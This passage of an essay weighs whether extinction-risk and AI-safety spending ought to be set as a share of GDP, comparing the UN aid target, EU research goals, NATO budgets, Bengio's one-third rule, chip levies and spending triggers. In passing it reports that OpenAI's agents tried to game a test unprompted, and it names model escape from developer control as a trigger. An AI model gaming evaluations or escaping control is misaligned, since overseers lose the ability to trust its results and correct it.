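For all developing countries together, the aid needed falls from 0.80 percent, close to the official target, to minus 0.14 percent. Poor countries had begun to save more, rich countries had grown much richer, and private money had replaced much of the aid, but the target stayed at 0.7 percent.

Clemens and Moss don't recommend 0.01 percent, because they think the method was never sound. The method implies that giving the poorest countries 0.7 percent of rich-country income in 2003 would have made them grow by 11 percent a year. They also cite the economist William Easterly's finding that, if aid had worked as the method assumes, Zambia's income per person would have reached $20,000 instead of about $600.

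The result is also unstable because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, 21 percent and 20.3 percent. If k is 4 instead of 3.5, the poorest countries need about five times as much foreign capital in 2003, and if k is 3, they need none. Jones's model is just as sensitive, for the same reason, near the point where the first dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety.

Few countries have ever given 0.7 percent. Before 2005, no government had promised in a UN forum to reach that level, although five had already exceeded it. Six European countries then pledged to reach it by 2015, but only Britain did. In 2024, according to the OECD, Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than 0.7 percent, while donors as a group gave about 0.33 percent.

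Some of what counts as aid is spent in the donor country. The rules let governments count the cost of housing refugees during their first year there, and in 2022 and 2023 Britain spent over a quarter of its aid budget this way. Clemens and Moss still think the target has probably succeeded as a lobbying tool, especially in Europe. They object to using a number chosen for lobbying as a guide to how much aid poor countries need.

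### Research and climate

At a 2002 meeting in Barcelona, EU leaders set a goal of spending 3 percent of GDP on research and development by 2010, with two-thirds of the money coming from business. They missed it, renewed it for 2020 and missed it again. The share rose by only about 0.4 percentage points in the two decades to 2023, when Sweden, Belgium, Austria and Germany were the only members above 3 percent.

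Research-spending targets have a weakness similar to that of the old 1 percent aid target, because governments promised an amount that other people would mostly have to spend. Governments can offer companies tax credits for research, but these also reward companies for classifying routine engineering as research. Changes in GDP can also make the share misleading. Ireland's GDP jumped by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper, so research fell as a share of GDP even though the work of Ireland's laboratories hadn't changed.

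A 0.5 percent target for spending on extinction risk would have both problems if it counted company spending. A government could miss the target because AI developers had cut their safety teams, or because an AI boom had raised GDP faster than anyone could hire people to do the work.

The economist Nicholas Stern's climate figure, by contrast, began as an estimate. In his 2006 review for the British government, he estimated that stabilising greenhouse gases would cost about 1 percent of world GDP a year by 2050, with a range from a saving of 1 percent to a cost of 3.5 percent. In 2008 he raised the estimate to 2 percent because the climate was changing faster than he had expected and he now favoured a stricter limit on the gases.

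People came to cite both numbers as the amount the world should spend. Stern had started from a limit on greenhouse gases and estimated the cost of meeting it. If solar panels become cheaper, that cost falls, and a government that keeps spending 2 percent is either cutting emissions more than the limit requires or wasting money. Jones's figures could be misread the same way, and the mistake would be harder to correct because nobody has defined an acceptable level of extinction risk or listed the measures that would achieve it.

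### What would carry over to 0.5 percent

The most obvious attraction of a GDP-share target is its simplicity. Clemens and Moss counted 407 mentions of the aid target in major English-language newspapers in a single year, about 35 years after the UN adopted it. A target of half a percent of GDP could catch on in the same way, but a formula that includes an elasticity probably won't.

In the United States, though, a simple numerical target can backfire. President Nixon's advisers avoided the aid target because they expected it to annoy Congress, and Henry Kissinger wrote of "our aversion to targetry". No later administration up to 2005 accepted the target. Aid could go ahead without American agreement, but a programme to make AI safer would be much weaker without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

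NATO can compare its members' spending because they have reported it under a common definition since 1963 and officials check the figures. Mitigation spending has no common definition and nobody checks it, so governments could meet much of a target by relabelling existing spending. If the United States counted the entire budget of the National Institutes of Health, it would be almost a third of the way to 0.5 percent without spending anything new. A rule like NATO's guideline that 20 percent of defence spending go to equipment would help. For example, reserving a fifth of the money for technical AI safety research would commit the United States to about $33 billion a year that would be harder to reach by relabelling, though the field could not absorb that much at present.

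A GDP-share target is also supposed to protect a budget from yearly cuts. Britain went further than most countries by writing its 0.7 percent aid target into law in 2015. The government cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, after the pandemic, and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027 to pay for defence, which had its own GDP-share target. The law made cutting aid politically harder, but two governments in a row did it anyway. Extinction prevention has no patients, soldiers or aid recipients to complain when its money goes elsewhere, so I expect its share would be easier to cut.

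Defence ministers can partly justify spending targets by pointing to what the money buys. War on the Rocks reports that defence spending as a share of GDP predicts a country's stock of ships, aircraft and other major weapons very well. Nobody has a comparable measure of safety from extinction, so a government could spend 0.5 percent of GDP on prevention for ten years without learning whether the risk had fallen.

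Changing the target later would be hard too. The aid figure survived long after the reasoning behind it no longer held, partly because campaigners treated any lower number as a broken promise. NATO will review its 5 percent commitment in 2029, which is a sensible precaution against this. A target for a danger as uncertain as AI would need more frequent reviews.

### Dividing the cost between countries

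A GDP share is better justified as a way to divide costs among countries. Suppose all countries fund a joint programme, each paying the same share of its GDP. If people everywhere value their lives at the same multiple of their income, every country gets the same benefit per dollar it pays. Every country would then break even on ten years of spending at 0.5 percent if the programme cut extinction risk by about 0.04 percentage points, the same figure as for the United States.

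The rule looks less fair if poorer people value their lives at a lower multiple of their income because they need the money for food and medicine. If the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is 1.5, a country with a tenth of American income that spent the same share of GDP would need a cut in risk about three times as large to break even, so it could reasonably ask to pay a smaller share.

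NATO already divides the cost of its common funds by a formula based on national income. The funds came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, and the United States pays roughly 14.9 percent, according to CSIS. The United States would pay far more under a strictly proportional rule, because its economy is larger than those of the EU and Britain combined. An income-based formula therefore leaves room for bargaining, but it provides a starting point and limits the free riding that keeps joint budgets low. If the United States, the EU, China and Britain each paid 0.1 percent of GDP into a common fund, they would raise about $81 billion a year.

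### A third of AI research budgets

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors tied safety spending to AI research instead of GDP. In their 2024 article in *Science*, they called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, had made a similar call in October 2023. (This is unrelated to the third of 1 percent of GDP in Jones's talks.)

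How much this would raise depends on what AI research costs, and companies don't publish comparable totals. If five developers each spend on computing at the rate Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, together they spend about $90 billion a year. A third of that is $30 billion, or 0.09 percent of US GDP. If only half of the computing is for research and the rest serves customers, a third of the research portion is $15 billion, or 0.05 percent. These estimates leave out salaries and smaller developers. AI research would have to cost about $490 billion a year for a third of it to equal 0.5 percent of GDP.

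The rule's clear advantage over a GDP share is that the safety budget grows when developers build faster. It also charges the companies that create the danger. But one-third is another round number, and the rule creates a strong incentive to relabel existing work. A company could comply by counting the work of making its models follow instructions as safety, without changing any experiments.

The field also could not absorb that much money at first. At $500,000 a post, $30 billion would pay for 60,000 people, more than fifty times the 2025 workforce, so most of it would have to go to computing. Requiring companies to report their research spending by category would be a more useful first step than the one-third rule, because a government cannot enforce any percentage without those reports.

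### Taxes on chips, computing and revenue

Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research but gives no rate. His reason for governments to step in is that AI laboratories impose "huge externalities" on everyone else. Other people bear most of the harm if something goes wrong, so laboratories left to themselves will almost certainly take too much risk.

A 1 percent levy on the $725 billion of capital spending that four technology companies planned for 2026 would raise $7.25 billion. That is 0.02 percent of US GDP, but nearly four times what philanthropies expect to give to AI safety this year. The table compares this levy with other rates and rules. The chip tax estimate is based on half of the capital spending going to chips, and none of the estimates account for companies buying less in response.

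| Source of money | Yearly amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, first-half 2026 rate | $0.3 billion | 0.001% |
| 1% levy on the four companies' capital spending | $7.25 billion | 0.02% |
| One third of AI research, low estimate | $15 billion | 0.05% |
| One third of AI research, higher estimate | $30 billion | 0.09% |
| 10% tax on chips | $36 billion | 0.11% |
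| The 0.5 percent benchmark | $163 billion | 0.5% |

The levy would lead companies to buy less equipment. If the four companies kept their total spending at $725 billion, including the tax, the levy would need a rate of 29 percent instead of 22 to fund the whole benchmark, and they would buy 22 percent less equipment. Some people would see that slowdown as a benefit. But the levy might also push data centres abroad, where the chips would be just as dangerous and the levy would raise nothing.

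Who pays depends on what the government taxes. Few companies make advanced chips, so a chip tax is easy to collect, but it falls equally on chips for a hospital's image scanner and chips for training the world's most powerful model. A levy on very large training runs targets the danger more closely, though developers could avoid it by splitting a run into smaller ones. A revenue levy misses a company that builds a dangerous model and uses it only internally.

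The best tax rate also would not necessarily raise the best research budget, because the rate depends on how much harm another chip does to other people and the budget depends on how much safety another dollar buys. A very harmful technology with no promising safety research would justify a high tax and a small research fund. Tying the budget to the tax also means that a crash in AI investment would cut safety research while the models already built remained in use.

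### Project budgets and spending triggers

Clemens and Moss would base aid on what a particular country needs. For Ghana, that means asking what the country lacks and which projects outsiders could usefully fund. They argue that the size of the French economy doesn't help answer those questions. The equivalent for extinction risk is to rank projects by cost-benefit analysis and fund them in order until the next one's benefits no longer justify its costs. With no preset floor or ceiling, total spending would be small if few projects passed that test and could exceed 0.5 percent of GDP if many did.

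This is the only approach here that estimates what each dollar buys, and Chevalier's asteroid calculation shows that it can be done for an extinction threat when the odds and the technology are reasonably well understood. For AI, the reduction in risk from each project is a guess, and adding up many guesses doesn't make them more reliable. Clemens and Moss describe a UN panel that admitted it could not estimate even roughly what the human development goals would cost, then published a widely cited total of $50 billion a year in extra aid. People could come to repeat the total for a list of AI safety projects in the same way, even though it would be just as unreliable.

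Project budgets can also be cut every year. Each item needs someone in the legislature to defend it, and countries have no common target to hold one another to. Budgeting by project works better for choosing what to buy than for securing the money.

Another option is to spend little until measurements show that the danger has grown. Asteroid defence has a similar trigger, since an international network warns governments when the chance of an impact passes 1 percent. For AI, the trigger could be a test showing that a model can help build a biological weapon or can escape its developer's control, or a count of serious incidents. In Jones's framework the best budget changes with the risk, so a trigger fits it better than a constant share does.

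Spending released by a trigger takes time to produce results. Suppose a trigger releases 0.5 percent of GDP a year, beginning three years before the danger arrives, and the AI safety workforce starts at 1,100 and doubles every year. The government could spend $490 billion in that time, but the researchers would use less than $8 billion. Triggers suit measures that can start quickly, such as restricting a model or distributing stockpiled masks, but training researchers has to begin before anyone can be sure they are needed. Developers would also have a reason to keep their models' scores just below the trigger's threshold, and in July OpenAI's agents tried to game a test without being told to.

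### The best case for a share, and the best case against

Someone who favours a GDP share can concede that 0.5 percent is arbitrary. The 2 percent target for defence was arbitrary too, and it probably still got European governments to spend more than they would have. Current spending on extinction risk is so far below 0.5 percent that a government would have many chances to stop on the way up if it ran out of projects to fund. Allies could hold one another to the target, and universities would have a reason to train people. If countries agreed to act together, they would need a rule for dividing the cost, and a share of GDP is the easiest one to negotiate. On this view the target is a commitment device, and it should come with a strict definition of what counts, outside auditors and an expiry date.

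One argument against a fixed share is that NATO members knew what they wanted to buy, such as tanks, and could count what they bought. A government with $163 billion a year for extinction risk and no comparable list of purchases would be under pressure to spend the money on anything that qualified. It could then announce that it had met its target while developers trained AI systems that nobody knew how to control. A rule that stopped one reckless training run might do more good than the entire budget, yet add almost nothing to spending as a share of GDP.

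The case against a GDP-share target seems stronger for a country acting alone, which can fund good projects without one. For a group of countries, the arguments for and against are more evenly matched, because the group needs a way to divide the bill. The countries could agree on the projects first and use GDP only to decide how much each country pays.
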